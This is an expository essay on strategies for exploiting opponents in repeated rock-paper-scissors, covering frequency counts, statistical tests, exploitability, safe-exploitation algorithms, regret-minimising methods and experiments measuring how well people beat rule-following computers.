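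A player can also try to detect when the opponent changes strategy, then restart the count. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) describes several programs that do this for opponents who switch between fixed strategies. One compares an older model of the opponent with a newer one and restarts if they differ by more than a set threshold. Another, BPR+, treats a drop in its own results as a sign of a change, and stores what it has learned in case the opponent returns to an old strategy. Some of these methods must assume that the opponent will keep the same strategy long enough for the program to learn.

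A player can treat three losses in a row as a simple alarm that the opponent's move frequencies have changed. If the player has settled on paper against an opponent who plays 80% rock, paper loses only 10% of rounds, so a false alarm occurs about once every 1,100 rounds on average. If the opponent then switches to 80% scissors, the alarm goes off after about five rounds. The alarm is much less useful if the opponent switches from 50% rock to 50% scissors, because it takes about 14 rounds to detect the change and gives a false alarm about every 84 rounds.

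### What frequency counts miss

All these methods estimate how often the opponent plays each shape and ignore the order of the moves. They cannot exploit an opponent who cycles through the three shapes, and they do worse than equilibrium play against some opponents, such as SwitchBot, the program that never repeats a move. A player who always beats SwitchBot's last move ties half the rounds and loses the other half, for a net score of −0.5 per round. The best response is to play the shape that loses to SwitchBot's last move, which earns +0.5 per round.

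The natural remedy is to keep separate counts of what the opponent does after rock, after paper and after scissors. Each count then gets only about a third of the observations. If the bias after each move is as weak as 50/25/25, the player needs roughly 220 moves instead of 73. Against an opponent who reacts to both players' last moves, the player needs nine counts and about 660 moves. A player with limited memory can't look for every possible rule at once.

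### Testing whether one set of frequencies is enough

A statistical test can help a player decide whether simple counts are adequate. The test that Ganzfried proposes checks whether an opponent's moves look like independent draws from a given set of probabilities, called the target. It has two parts:

- A chi-squared test checks the frequencies. For each shape, it takes the difference between the observed and expected counts, squares it and divides by the expected count. The sum of the three results is large if the counts are far from the target.
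- A runs test checks the order. A run is an unbroken stretch of one shape, so rock, rock, paper, paper, rock contains three runs. Too many runs suggest that the opponent avoids repeating moves, and too few that they repeat more than chance would predict.

The player rejects the target if either part gives a result whose probability under the target is 2.5% or less. This keeps the risk of rejecting a true target to about 5%.

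When the target is equal probabilities, the cycling opponent passes the chi-squared test perfectly. But they produce 99 runs in 99 rounds, while random play would produce about 67, with a standard deviation of less than 5, so the runs test easily rejects the target.

The test can also catch an opponent who favours rock, then paper, then scissors for 50 rounds each, at 60%. Favouring one shape at a time creates longer and therefore fewer runs. The 150 rounds contain about 85 runs on average, compared with about 101 for equilibrium play. That is usually enough to reject equilibrium play, but the player would not know why, because an opponent with a constant habit of repeating moves could produce the same result.

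To check directly whether the opponent's play is stationary, meaning that its probabilities stay the same, the player can test recent moves against the frequencies from earlier rounds. In the two-block example, ten moves after the change would typically include eight scissors, where the old frequencies predict one. This gives a chi-squared statistic of about 55, and anything above 7.4 is enough to reject stationarity. The result is only approximate, because the test is unreliable with such small expected counts and the earlier frequencies are themselves estimates. Repeating the test every round also raises the chance of a false alarm above 5%.

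Ganzfried suggests using the counts more cautiously. The player starts with equilibrium play for a set number of rounds, then tests once whether the opponent is doing the same. If the test rejects this, the player switches to best responses based on the counts. Otherwise, the player keeps to equilibrium play for the rest of the match. But after 50 rounds, a 50/25/25 opponent would pass the test about half the time, and the player would then miss a gain of 0.25 per round for the rest of the match. An opponent who begins a new, biased block after the test would also go undetected.

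The same problem affects Ganzfried's results for people. In the data, 500 people each played 50 rounds against a computer, and statistical tests rejected equilibrium play for 195 of them, or 39%. Fifty rounds are too few to support Ganzfried's conclusion that the other 61% were following the equilibrium strategy. The rejections are more informative. Only 27 people failed the chi-squared test, while 178 failed the runs test, so most of the detectable patterns were in the order of the moves, which a simple count would miss.

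## The risk of departing from equilibrium and ways to limit it

A player who acts on a count of the opponent's moves no longer chooses rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, and so gives up the guarantee of breaking even on average. How much the player can lose depends on how unequal the probabilities become and how well the opponent can exploit them.

### Exploitability

The exploitability of a strategy is the average amount it loses per round to the opponent best able to beat it. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, define it as the value of the game, which is 0 here, minus the strategy's payoff against that opponent. If a player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities x, y and z, an opponent wins an average of z − y per round by always playing rock, x − z by always playing paper and y − x by always playing scissors. The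 exploitability is the largest of these three amounts. The amounts add up to 0, so unless x, y and z are equal, at least one amount is positive and an opponent can win on average.

The table compares the exploitability of several strategies with what they earn from an opponent who plays 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors.

| Player's strategy (rock/paper/scissors, %) | Average against 50/25/25 | Exploitability |
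|---|---|---|
| 33/33/33 | 0 | 0 |
| 33/43/23 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 25/50/25 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 33/58/8 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 33/67/0 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 0/100/0 | 0.25 | 1 |

The player can exploit this opponent with the least risk for a given gain by playing scissors less and paper more. Moving a probability of 0.1 from scissors to paper gains 0.05 per round and raises the exploitability by 0.1, so the player gains 0.5 for each unit of worst-case loss. Taking weight from rock as well gains less per unit of risk, because rock protects the player against scissors. This is why 33/58/8 gains twice as much as 25/50/25 for the same risk.

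Once the player stops using scissors, they can play paper more often only by playing rock less often, and each extra unit of worst-case loss then adds only 0.125 to the gain. The first third of the possible worst-case loss therefore brings two thirds of the possible gain.

### Traps

The best argument for equilibrium play is that past moves can't prove what the opponent will do next. McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, point out that every method of modelling an opponent relies on assumptions, and that an opponent who violates them can exploit the player using the model. For example, an opponent who knows that the player is counting moves can do the same count, predict the player's next move and beat it.

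An apparently biased opponent may be setting a trap. Suppose a player begins with 50 rounds of equilibrium play to observe the opponent, as Ganzfried suggests, and then plays the best response to a count of all the opponent's moves so far. In those 50 rounds the opponent plays rock 40 times, and paper and scissors 5 times each, so the player switches to paper. If the opponent now plays only scissors, the player loses 18 rounds in a row before scissors makes up more than a third of the count and rock becomes the best response.

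The opponent in this example loses nothing on average by setting the bait, whereas a poker player who pretends to be weak usually loses something by doing so. Ganzfried recognises the danger from deceptive opponents, but the test for random play gives no protection here, because the opponent fails it on purpose to set the trap.

A player who counts moves can also lose to an opponent with no such plan. RotateBot, which cycles through rock, paper and scissors, beats a player who counts all its past moves by about a third of a point per round. Whenever the three counts are equal, the player chooses at random and breaks even on average. After RotateBot plays rock, the player chooses paper and ties with RotateBot's paper. The player then chooses paper again and loses to scissors.

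More careful statistics reduce the risk of misjudging an opponent whose strategy is fixed. Ganzfried and Sun (2016) warn against relying on a single estimate of the opponent's strategy and prefer a probability distribution over the opponent's possible strategies. The method in *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* uses a set of strategies that contains the true one with high probability, so its average payoff is also above the safe level with high probability. Such methods can't rule out a trap, however, because an opponent can deliberately switch to a strategy outside any set based on earlier rounds.

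The strength of this argument depends on the opponent. To set a trap, an opponent must be able to guess how the player learns and have a reason to exploit it. A skilled human or another learning program might do this, but a program with a fixed strategy can't.

### Gifts, and why this game has none

In some games, a player can exploit an opponent without taking any risk. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, call a method safe if its expected total payoff over the match is at least what equilibrium play guarantees, whatever the opponent does. According to Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured that no safe method could exploit an opponent, then disproved it.

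Their solution depends on gifts, which an opponent gives by playing a strategy that is not a best response to one of the player's equilibrium strategies. Such a strategy loses something even to a cautious player. The player keeps a running total of these gifts and may later risk up to that amount.

Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move that lost to each of the other three. Equilibrium play would still use only rock, paper and scissors, so an opponent who chose the fourth move would always lose a point. A player who gained a point this way could then risk playing paper with certainty in one later round, because even if the opponent answered with scissors, the player would lose only the point already gained.

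Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every opponent strategy is a best response to the only equilibrium strategy. The account of gifts stays at 0, so a player who insists on complete safety must play the equilibrium strategy for the whole match.

Winning a few rounds by luck doesn't make it safe to take risks. A player who took risks only when ahead would sometimes lose those lucky wins to a good opponent but would have no way to recover unlucky losses, so the average would be below 0. No method that ever departs from equal probabilities is safe. An opponent who knew the method could play at random until the departure, choose the best reply for that one round and then play at random again. The player's expected total would be negative, though perhaps only slightly.

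### A small allowance for losses

Even if exploitation always carries some risk, the player can limit it. McCracken and Bowling call a strategy ε-safe if its exploitability is no more than ε. Their algorithm, Safe Policy Selection, uses an allowance to set ε before each round. The player chooses the ε-safe strategy that looks best against the current model of the opponent, then adjusts the allowance by that strategy's average payoff against the move the opponent played.

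This is almost the same as an account of gifts, but the player also adds a small unearned amount each round. In rock-paper-scissors, McCracken and Bowling add 1 in the first round, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on, so the player has something to risk even though the opponent gives no gifts.

Suppose the model always recommends paper and the opponent always shows scissors. In the first round the allowance is 1, so the player plays paper with certainty and loses 1. The allowance falls to 0, then rises to 1/2 for the second round. The player now chooses paper 75% of the time and rock 25%, for an average loss of 1/2. In the third round the allowance is 1/3, so the player chooses paper two thirds of the time and rock one third.

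In the worst case, the expected losses add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … over the match, or about 6.3 net losses in 300 rounds and 7.5 in 1,000. If the opponent is biased, the player's winnings increase the allowance, and the limit soon matters much less.

Jeary and Turrini object that the method is safe only in an infinitely long match, where the average loss per round shrinks to 0. The objection is correct, but an average loss of less than 0.01 per round over 1,000 rounds is small.

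McCracken and Bowling tested the method on 24 programs from the first international rock-paper-scissors programming competition, using each program's predictions as the model. Fifteen improved their total scores significantly, and none did significantly worse. One program, RussRocker4, lost by an average of 519 points per 1,000 rounds to the strongest entrant, Iocaine Powder, but by only 14 with the safeguard. It still beat the weakest entrant by 992 points, exactly as before. (Some tournament programs have a simpler safeguard and play at random once they fall behind.)

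Safe Policy Selection made little difference to the strongest programs, which seldom lost heavily. McCracken and Bowling compare the safeguard to insurance. In matches that a program was already winning, it lowered the program's score by about 4.5 points on average. They have no proof that the reduction is always so small, and in two matches against one opponent it was several hundred points.

### Restricted Nash response

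A player can also balance the possible gain against the risk by choosing how far to trust the model of the opponent. Johanson and colleagues developed a way to do this for poker, called the restricted Nash response. The player assumes that the opponent follows the modeled strategy with probability q and otherwise plays as well as possible against the player. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes this as a modified game that begins with a chance event whose outcome only the opponent sees. The restricted Nash response is the player's equilibrium strategy in that game.

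Suppose the opponent plays 50/25/25 with probability q and is otherwise a perfect counter-player, who knows the player's probabilities but not the move the player is about to make. The player's average payoff is

q × (average against 50/25/25) − (1 − q) × exploitability

Moving weight from scissors to paper gains 0.5 for each unit of exploitability, so it is worthwhile if 0.5q is more than 1 − q, which means q is above 2/3. After that, moving weight from rock to paper gains only 0.125 per unit, so it is worthwhile if 0.125q is more than 1 − q, which means q is above 8/9. The best choice is therefore

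- equilibrium play if q is below 2/3;
- rock with probability 1/3 and paper with probability 2/3 if q is between 2/3 and 8/9;
- always paper if q is above 8/9.

The same thresholds follow from the opponent's overall move frequencies. If q is below 2/3, the biased opponent's rocks make up less than a third of all moves, and the counter-player can choose moves that make all three shapes equally frequent, leaving the player nothing to exploit. If q is above 8/9, scissors makes up less than a third of all moves even if the counter-player always plays it, so paper is the best response.

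At q = 0.8, always playing paper earns 0.25 in 80% of cases and loses 1 in the other 20%, for an average of 0. Playing rock a third of the time and paper two thirds earns about 0.07 on average. A player who is 80% sure of facing the biased opponent should therefore exploit the bias, but not by always playing paper.

A stronger bias justifies exploitation at much lower confidence. If q is the probability that the opponent plays 80/10/10, the thresholds for q are about 42% and 74%.

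Johanson and colleagues prove that every restricted Nash response is also the best reply to the model among all strategies that are no more exploitable. A player who finds it hard to estimate q can therefore start from an acceptable worst-case loss instead. The researchers did this in their poker experiments, choosing q to give an exploitability of about 0.1 small bets per hand. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) applies a similar idea to other games small enough for a computer to search completely. It calculates the exact worst-case loss of each candidate reply, so the limit holds even if the opponent model is wrong.

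In the poker experiments, full best responses did badly against opponents they weren't built to beat. The best response to a program called PsOpti4 won 137 thousandths of a small bet per hand from it, but lost an average of 129 across all eight opponents. The restricted response won 85 from PsOpti4 and an average of 43 across all eight. A strategy close to equilibrium won only 36 from PsOpti4 but averaged 56, slightly more than the restricted response. This is a good argument for equilibrium play in poker but not in rock-paper-scissors, where equilibrium play would have averaged 0.

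Restricted Nash response requires a definite weakness to exploit. Ganzfried (2022), in *Safe Equilibrium*, considers an opponent who is rational with some probability and otherwise tries to do the player as much harm as possible. In a zero-sum game, a rational opponent also tries to do the player as much harm as possible, so a player with no more specific idea of the opponent returns to equilibrium play.

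### Regret and multiplicative weights

Regret is the difference between what the best single move, played every round, would have earned against the opponent's actual moves and what the player earned. If an opponent plays rock 150 times in 300 rounds, and paper and scissors 75 times each, always playing paper would have earned 75 net wins. A player who finished with 60 has a regret of 15.

A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret per round shrinks towards 0 as the match gets longer, whatever the opponent does. A standard example is multiplicative weights, also called Hedge. The player

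1. gives each move a weight of 1;
2. chooses each move with a probability proportional to its weight;
3. after each round, multiplies the weight of the move that would have won by e^η and the weight of the move that would have lost by e^−η;
4. repeats steps 2 and 3.

The number η is the learning rate. If η is 0.1 and the opponent begins with rock, the player's next probabilities are about 33% for rock, 37% for paper and 30% for scissors. The player moves gradually towards the best response to the full count.

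With a suitable learning rate, the expected regret after T rounds with K possible moves is at most √(2T ln K), a bound that McCracken and Bowling quote. For rock-paper-scissors, this is about 26 net wins over 300 rounds, or 0.086 per round, and 47 over 1,000 rounds, or 0.047 per round. The per-round bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

Against the 50/25/25 opponent, a player who uses multiplicative weights for 300 rounds is guaranteed an expected result of at least 49 net wins and should get about 60. A player who uses a full count gets about 70. Multiplicative weights gives up those 10 or so net wins but limits the expected loss against any other opponent to 26. The totals for always playing rock, always playing paper and always playing scissors add up to 0, so the best of them is never negative, and the expected total for multiplicative weights is at most 26 below it.

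An opponent who knows the algorithm can make it lose. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *No Coin Left Behind*, show that such an opponent gains nothing in rock-paper-scissors by sticking to equal probabilities, but can gain an amount proportional to ηT by alternating between strategies, where η is the learning rate and T is the number of rounds. With the usual learning rate, this gain is proportional to √T, so losses on the order of the regret bound can occur.

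RotateBot does this without any information about its opponent. It gains about η/3 per round, or 8 net wins over 300 rounds, from a player who uses multiplicative weights. That is far less than the 100 it would win from a player who relies on a full count of its past moves, but it is still odd for a player to lose to a program they could beat every round.

This is because regret is measured against single moves, each of which averages 0 against RotateBot. McCracken and Bowling note that Hedge can choose among whole strategies instead. For example, it can choose among the 27 rules that assign a reply to each possible last move of the opponent, one of which always beats RotateBot. With these rules, the regret bound over 1,000 rounds rises from 47 to 81, while the best rule earns nearly 1,000 against RotateBot. Adding more rules raises the bound only slowly because it depends on the logarithm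 of their number.

Müller and colleagues offer an algorithm with a much smaller possible loss. It mixes equilibrium play with a no-regret algorithm, which has a tiny share at first. Whenever the results suggest that equilibrium play is missing a large enough gain, the share doubles and the no-regret algorithm restarts. Its expected loss is never more than 2 net wins, however long the match lasts, and its winnings against a fixed biased opponent still grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

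This guarantee needs very long matches. With the published settings for 1,000 rounds, the no-regret algorithm starts with a share of only 0.7%, and the first doubling against the 50/25/25 opponent would take about 2,250 rounds, so the player would effectively use equilibrium play throughout. The algorithm is designed for a player who sees only their own payoff. Müller and colleagues note that the problem is simpler if the player can also work out what the other moves would have earned, as in ordinary rock-paper-scissors.

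### When the best move changes

A small regret is a weak guarantee if no single move is good for the whole match. Against the earlier opponent who favours rock, paper and scissors in turn for fifty rounds each, a player could have no regret and still miss the 60 net wins available from changing moves at the right times.

The player can aim for a higher standard by treating every plan with at most two changes of move as a separate option for Hedge. There are 133,209 such plans for 150 rounds, which gives a regret bound of about 59.5. The best plan earns 60 net wins, so the player is sure of only about half a net win, which is useless in practice. With blocks of 500 rounds instead of 50, the best plan earns 600 and the bound is about 222, so the player is sure of at least 378.

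A shortcut called Fixed Share avoids the need to track all these plans. It uses just three weights, as before, but after each round it takes a small fraction of the total weight and divides it equally among the moves. No move's weight can then fall so low that it takes a long time to recover.

Suppose the opponent plays 80% rock for 40 rounds and then 80% scissors for 40, and each move appears as often as its probability predicts. Ordinary multiplicative weights then takes 20 rounds of the second block to favor rock over paper, the same as counting all past moves. Fixed Share with a learning rate of 0.5 and a shared fraction of 5% takes four rounds. But it still plays the other moves some of the time, so in a long block it earns about 0.6 per round instead of 0.7.

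Faster learning also makes the player easier to exploit. At a learning rate of 0.5, ordinary multiplicative weights loses about 0.15 per round to RotateBot, but less than 0.03 at the slower rate suited to 300 rounds.

### Comparing the guarantees

The table gives expected net wins over 300 rounds. The last column is the loss against the worst possible opponent.

| Method | What the gain depends on | Gain against 50/25/25 | Possible loss |
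|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium play | No gain | 0 | 0 |
| Always paper | The opponent keeps favouring rock | 75 | 300 |
| Best response to a full count | Move frequencies stay the same | About 70 | At least 200 |
| Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | The opponent keeps favouring rock | 50 | 100 |
| Safe Policy Selection with a full count | Move frequencies stay the same | Somewhat less than 70 | About 6 |
| Multiplicative weights | One move is good for the whole match | About 60, at least 49 | At most 26 |

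Safe Policy Selection looks like the best compromise in a match of this length, although only multiplicative weights guarantees a gain. McCracken and Bowling also tried Hedge as a safeguard, letting it choose between each program's move and a random one. Hedge helped many of the weaker programs but significantly lowered the scores of five of the stronger ones, whereas Safe Policy Selection did not significantly lower them.

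All these limits apply to the result of the whole match, so they don't protect a lead. After 200 rounds against a 50/25/25 opponent, a player using Safe Policy Selection might be 50 net wins ahead and have an allowance of more than 50. If the opponent then turned out to be a good counter-player, the player could lose the entire lead without breaking the limit. A simple remedy is to cap the allowance at, say, 5. From then on, the player could expect to lose at most 5 net wins plus any small amounts later added to the allowance. A cap of this size would rarely restrict play against an opponent who really was biased.

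## People against computers that keep one strategy

A computer with a fixed strategy can't switch to exploit a player's reply, so playing the best response to it carries no risk in the long run. In the experiments below, the researchers wrote the computer's strategy, so they knew how much a perfect reply would earn and could measure how far people fell short. Most players had to work out what kind of strategy they faced, and some did not know that they were playing a computer.

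### A computer that favours one shape

Dyson and Asad (2021) analysed ten experiments in *A micro-genesis account of longer-form reinforcement learning in structured and unstructured environments*. In three of them, 108 students each played four blocks of 90 rounds with the usual scoring. In two blocks, the computer chose one shape two thirds of the time, and it favoured the same shape in both. In the other two, it played all three shapes equally often, in random order.

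If the biased computer split its other moves evenly, a player who always beat its favourite shape would win two thirds of the rounds and lose a sixth. That is a net score of 0.5 per round, or 90 net wins over the two blocks, compared with 0 for equilibrium play.

People won 43.8% of rounds against the biased computer. This is clearly more than the third they would have won with equilibrium play, but only about 30% of the way from there to the best response's win rate. To win that often, a player has to choose the right shape in about 54% of rounds. Lack of evidence is a poor explanation for the shortfall, because by the calculation used earlier, about 14 moves are enough to rank the best reply above the next best with 95% reliability. Even a player who remembered only the computer's last move and always played the shape that beat it would have won half the rounds.

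But the figure probably understates how well people did. Dyson and Asad wanted to compare what people do after wins, losses and ties, so they left out anyone who always changed or always repeated their move after one of these results. This would have excluded someone who found the right shape early and stuck to it. Only 73 of the 108 people who faced the biased computer remained, compared with 84 of the 100 who faced a computer that adapted to them.

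People won about 33% of rounds against the computer that played each shape equally often, the same as equilibrium play. They could have done better, because the program shuffled 30 rocks, 30 papers and 30 scissors instead of choosing each move independently. A player who kept an exact count could have predicted the remaining moves increasingly well and finished a block with roughly 11 more wins than losses. There is no sign in the average win rate that anyone did this.

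### How large the bias has to be

In rock-paper-scissors, a computer that plays one shape two thirds of the time is very biased. In *Do We Detect and Exploit Mixed Strategy Play by Opponents?*, Shachat and Swarthout (2003) tested how far a computer has to depart from equilibrium before people take advantage. They used a simpler game with two moves, Left and Right. The row player receives 1 token from the column player if both choose Left, 2 tokens if both choose Right, and nothing if they choose differently. In equilibrium, both choose Left two thirds of the time, and the row player wins 2/3 of a token per round on average.

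Each of 102 students played 200 rounds, half of them as row players and half as column players. A token was worth ten cents. The computer chose each move independently, playing Left with a fixed probability that ranged from 19% to 91% across students. Shachat and Swarthout told the students that they would face the same decision maker throughout, but not that it was a computer. The screen listed all earlier moves, so the students didn't have to remember them.

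By the last 100 rounds, 69 of the 102 students had moved clearly towards the best response. They reliably earned more than the equilibrium payoff when the computer's frequency of Left was more than about fifteen percentage points from two thirds. Column players were less consistent against computers that chose Left too rarely, and some failed to exploit a frequency as low as 30%.

The limit of fifteen points partly reflects how hard it is to detect small gains. Suppose the computer chose Left 75% of the time. A row player who always replied with Left could expect only about 8 tokens more than equilibrium play over the last 100 rounds, while luck alone shifts the total by about 4 tokens in either direction. A statistical test will often miss this gain even if the player replies perfectly. The bias is also hard for the player to find, because telling 75% from two thirds takes about 73 moves,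 as many as finding the best reply to the 50/25/25 opponent in rock-paper-scissors.

Individual players differed widely. One column player chose Left in 56% of rounds against a computer that chose Left in 51%, although the best response was always Left. Another faced a computer that chose Left at almost the same rate, 52.5%, and chose Left in all but one of the 200 rounds.

Shachat and Swarthout explain these differences with a model based on recency weighting. Before each round, the player draws a belief about the computer at random, centred on a weighted count of its past moves, and plays the best reply to that belief. The weight a move keeps from one round to the next ranged from 0.46 to 1.01 across people, with a median of about 0.85. A weight of 0.85 corresponds to a memory of about seven rounds, even though the whole history was on the screen. But the estimates are rough, and for 39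 of the 102 students the model predicted the last 100 choices worse than a constant frequency of Left did.

### Computers that follow a rule

Sundvall and Dyson (2022), in *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement*, tested people against computers biased only in the order of their moves. In each of two experiments, 40 people played four blocks of 90 rounds. In two of the blocks, the computer followed a rule 70% of the time and otherwise chose at random, so it played the predicted move in about 80% of rounds. The best reply therefore earned 0.70 per round.

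Both are simple rules described earlier. In the first experiment, the computer usually played the shape that loses to its own last move. A player who tried to beat that last move, as a frequency counter with a one-move memory does, would lose 80% of rounds. In the second experiment, the computer usually played the shape that beats its own last move.

People won 49% of rounds and lost 24% in the first experiment, for a net score of 0.26. In the second, they won 47% and lost 26%, for a net score of 0.21. They earned about a third of the available score, but few individuals were close to this average. Of the 80 people, 35 won significantly more than a third of rounds in both blocks against the rule-following computer, 27 did so in one block, and 18 in neither. Those who failed played more or less at random.

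Playing for money made no noticeable difference to how often people beat the rule-following computer. In half the blocks of the second experiment, each point was worth ten pence, and people won 48% of rounds in those blocks and 47% in the others.

### Seven rules of increasing complexity

Brockbank and Vul (2024), in *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior*, varied how complicated the computer's rule was. Brockbank's doctoral thesis, *Building Mental Models of Others Over Repeated Interactions* (2023), describes the same experiment in detail. The participants were 218 students, but the results exclude one because of a technical fault. Each played 300 rounds against one of seven computers, with the 3/0/−1 scoring explained earlier. They knew only one thing about their opponent, that it would stay the same.

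Every computer followed its rule 90% of the time. Four of them used the simple rules, which depend on a single earlier move. The other three used more information:

- The win-repeat computer used the result-based rule described earlier, repeating its move after a win and changing it after a loss or a tie.
- The tie-repeat computer repeated its move after a tie, played the shape that beats its last move after a win, and played the shape that loses to its last move after a loss.
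- The nine-case computer based its next move on both the last result and how it had changed its move the time before. Three results and three kinds of change make nine cases to learn.

A player who knows any of these rules can win 90% of rounds and lose 5%, which is worth 2.65 points per round, or 795 in total. The table gives the win rates that Cross and colleagues report. The scores are approximate, calculated as if people lost and tied equally often in the rounds they did not win.

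| Opponent or player | Win rate | Points in 300 rounds | Share of the available gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium play, any opponent | 33.3% | 200 | 0% |
| People against the nine-case computer | 34.1% | 208 | 1% |
| People against the tie-repeat computer | 39.7% | 267 | 11% |
| People against the win-repeat computer | 41.3% | 284 | 14% |
| People against the four simple rules | 57.9–66.5% | 458–548 | 43–59% |
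| A player who knows the rule | 90% | 795 | 100% |

People did no better than chance against the nine-case computer, but they did significantly better than chance against the other six. Brockbank's thesis gives 59.1% as the lowest win rate against a simple rule.

Against the simple rules, people learned quickly and kept winning for most of the match. In the last 100 rounds they won more often than chance after every possible previous move, so they had learned the whole rule. Against the win-repeat and tie-repeat computers, they did better than chance only in the last 100 rounds, and even then they won reliably only after ties.

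Win rates varied widely between people, as in Sundvall and Dyson's experiments. Brockbank's standard errors imply that win rates against the simple rules had a standard deviation of 17 or 18 percentage points across people, when luck alone would produce about 3. Some players must have won close to 90% of the time while others stayed near a third. For the win-repeat and tie-repeat computers, the standard deviation was about 11 points, so an average of 41% more likely means that a few people did well than that everyone did slightly better than chance.

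### Win-stay/lose-shift

Habit may be one reason for these shortfalls. The best-known habit in repeated games is win-stay/lose-shift, which means repeating a move after a win and changing it after a loss. It is a natural way to learn from experience, but it makes a player predictable and can conflict with the best reply to a particular opponent.

The evidence that people have this habit is mixed. In *Negative outcomes evoke cyclic irrational decisions in Rock, Paper, Scissors* (Dyson, Wilbiks and colleagues, 2016), 31 people played 225 rounds against a computer that chose each move with equal probability. People changed their move more often than chance after losses and ties, but their tendency to repeat a move after wins was not significant. After a tie, they favoured the move that beats the one they had just played. According to *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper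 reflect individual traits*, changing the size of the reward in an earlier experiment affected how often people repeated a move after a win, but not how often they changed moves after a loss.

Other experiments found less win-stay/lose-shift behavior, or none. In Sundvall and Dyson's blocks against a computer that played all shapes equally often, people on average did not repeat or change moves more than chance would predict after any result. In each block, between 5 and 9 of the 40 people repeated moves significantly often after wins, and between 4 and 11 changed moves significantly often after losses. *Rock-Paper-Scissors Play* (Zhang, Moisan and Gonzalez, 2021) reports that among 90 people who played 100 rounds against one another, the last result significantly affected the next move for only 36, some of whom did the opposite of win-stay/lose-shift.

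The word "irrational" in the 2016 paper's title is too harsh for such habits in this setting. Against a computer that uses equal probabilities, any pattern of play does as well on average as random play, so the players had no reason to avoid patterns. The same reasoning applies to *Man versus Nash* (Shachat, Swarthout and Wei, 2011), which found that only a minority of people played their equilibrium strategy against a computer that played its own.

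A better test is whether the habit prevents people from exploiting an opponent. The table compares the win rates people achieved with the long-run win rate of a player who follows the habit strictly, repeating every winning move and switching at random to one of the other two shapes after a loss or a tie.

| Computer | Strict win-stay/lose-shift | People | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays one shape two thirds of the time | 44% | 44% | 67% |
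| Usually plays the shape that loses to its last move | 29% | 49% | 80% |
| Usually plays the shape that beats its last move | 29% | 47% | 80% |
| Win-repeat | 17% | 41% | 90% |
| Tie-repeat | 17% | 40% | 90% |

Against the biased computer, the habit alone would produce almost exactly the win rate that people had. But after 48% of losses, people repeated the losing move twice in a row, which a strict follower of the habit would never do. Many had apparently settled on a good move and kept it through an occasional loss.

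People did far better against all four rule-following computers in the table than they would have by following win-stay/lose-shift. A milder habit of changing only after a loss would win 47.5% of rounds against the win-repeat computer but only 5% against the tie-repeat one, whereas people did about equally well against both. Win-stay/lose-shift may slow some players down, but it can't be the main obstacle.

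Sundvall and Dyson reached a similar conclusion. In their first experiment, the best reply after a loss was to change move, as people tend to do. In the second, it was to repeat the losing move. People found the best reply after a loss no more often in the first experiment than in the second.

Over both experiments, people chose the best reply 60% of the time after a win, 50% after a tie and 43% after a loss. Practice can explain the high figure after wins, because players who know the rule win more often and so get more practice at what to do next. But losses and ties were about equally common, so practice does not explain the difference between them. Sundvall and Dyson's explanation is that losing itself disrupts learning, which is plausible, though their data don't show how.

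### Finding the rule and using it

To exploit a rule-following computer, a player has to think of the right rule, check it against past rounds, and work out the winning move in each new round. The evidence mostly suggests that thinking of the rule is the difficult step.

The win-repeat and tie-repeat rules are harder to notice than the simple rules because the player has to think of separating the rounds by result. Someone who only looks at what the computer does after rock, for instance, will see it play all three shapes. The amount a player has to remember can't fully explain the difficulty, since both kinds of rule have three cases. The simple rules have one for each possible last move, and people handled all three. The win-repeat and tie-repeat rules have one for each result, and people mastered only what to do after a tie.

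People won more than a third of rounds against these two computers, which shows that they had noticed something. A player who ignored both the results and the computer's moves would win exactly a third in the long run, whatever patterns their own moves followed. For example, a player who always repeats the same shape against the win-repeat computer wins often after ties but rarely after wins or losses, which averages out to a third.

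Zhang and colleagues found another kind of partial learning, in which people learned when to change their move more easily than what to change to. One of their computers usually repeated its move after a loss and, after a win, switched to the shape that loses to its last move. The best reply is to repeat a winning move and to follow a losing move with the shape that beats it. People learned to repeat after a win but had difficulty choosing the right shape after a loss. Another computer usually repeated its move after a win and, after a loss, switched to the shape that beats its last move. Against this computer, people learned to change after losing but again had trouble choosing the right shape.

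The direct test would be to tell people the rule and see how well they play, but none of these experiments did this. Cross and colleagues tried it with a program based on a language model, which had roughly matched people's results against six of the seven computers. When told the rule, the program won over 80% of rounds against every computer except the nine-case one. They conclude that the main difficulty is coming up with the right hypothesis, and that the nine-case rule is also hard to apply. This supports the other evidence, but a program's difficulties may differ from a person's, and Cross and colleagues say the idea still needs testing on people.

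People's failure to use what they know probably matters more when the computer favours one shape. That bias is easy to see and the best reply never changes, yet the people in Dyson and Asad's analysis chose it only about half the time. Some may have been unwilling to keep playing the same move, which feels predictable even when the opponent isn't trying to predict it.

### From computers to ordinary play

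Such caution would be sensible against a person, who might be setting a trap, and some players had reason to think they faced a person. To hide the computer, Shachat and Swarthout paired each student with another and held back the computers' moves until both students had chosen, so that the opponent seemed to respond at a human pace. Brockbank asked participants afterwards whether they thought they had played a real person, but the thesis does not analyse the answers.

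The experiments may also underestimate what people can do when they try hard. Brockbank's participants received course credit and took an average of eleven and a half minutes to play 300 rounds, or 2.3 seconds per round, including time spent looking at the result. Someone who wrote down the moves and sorted them by the previous round's result could find the win-repeat rule in a few dozen rounds.

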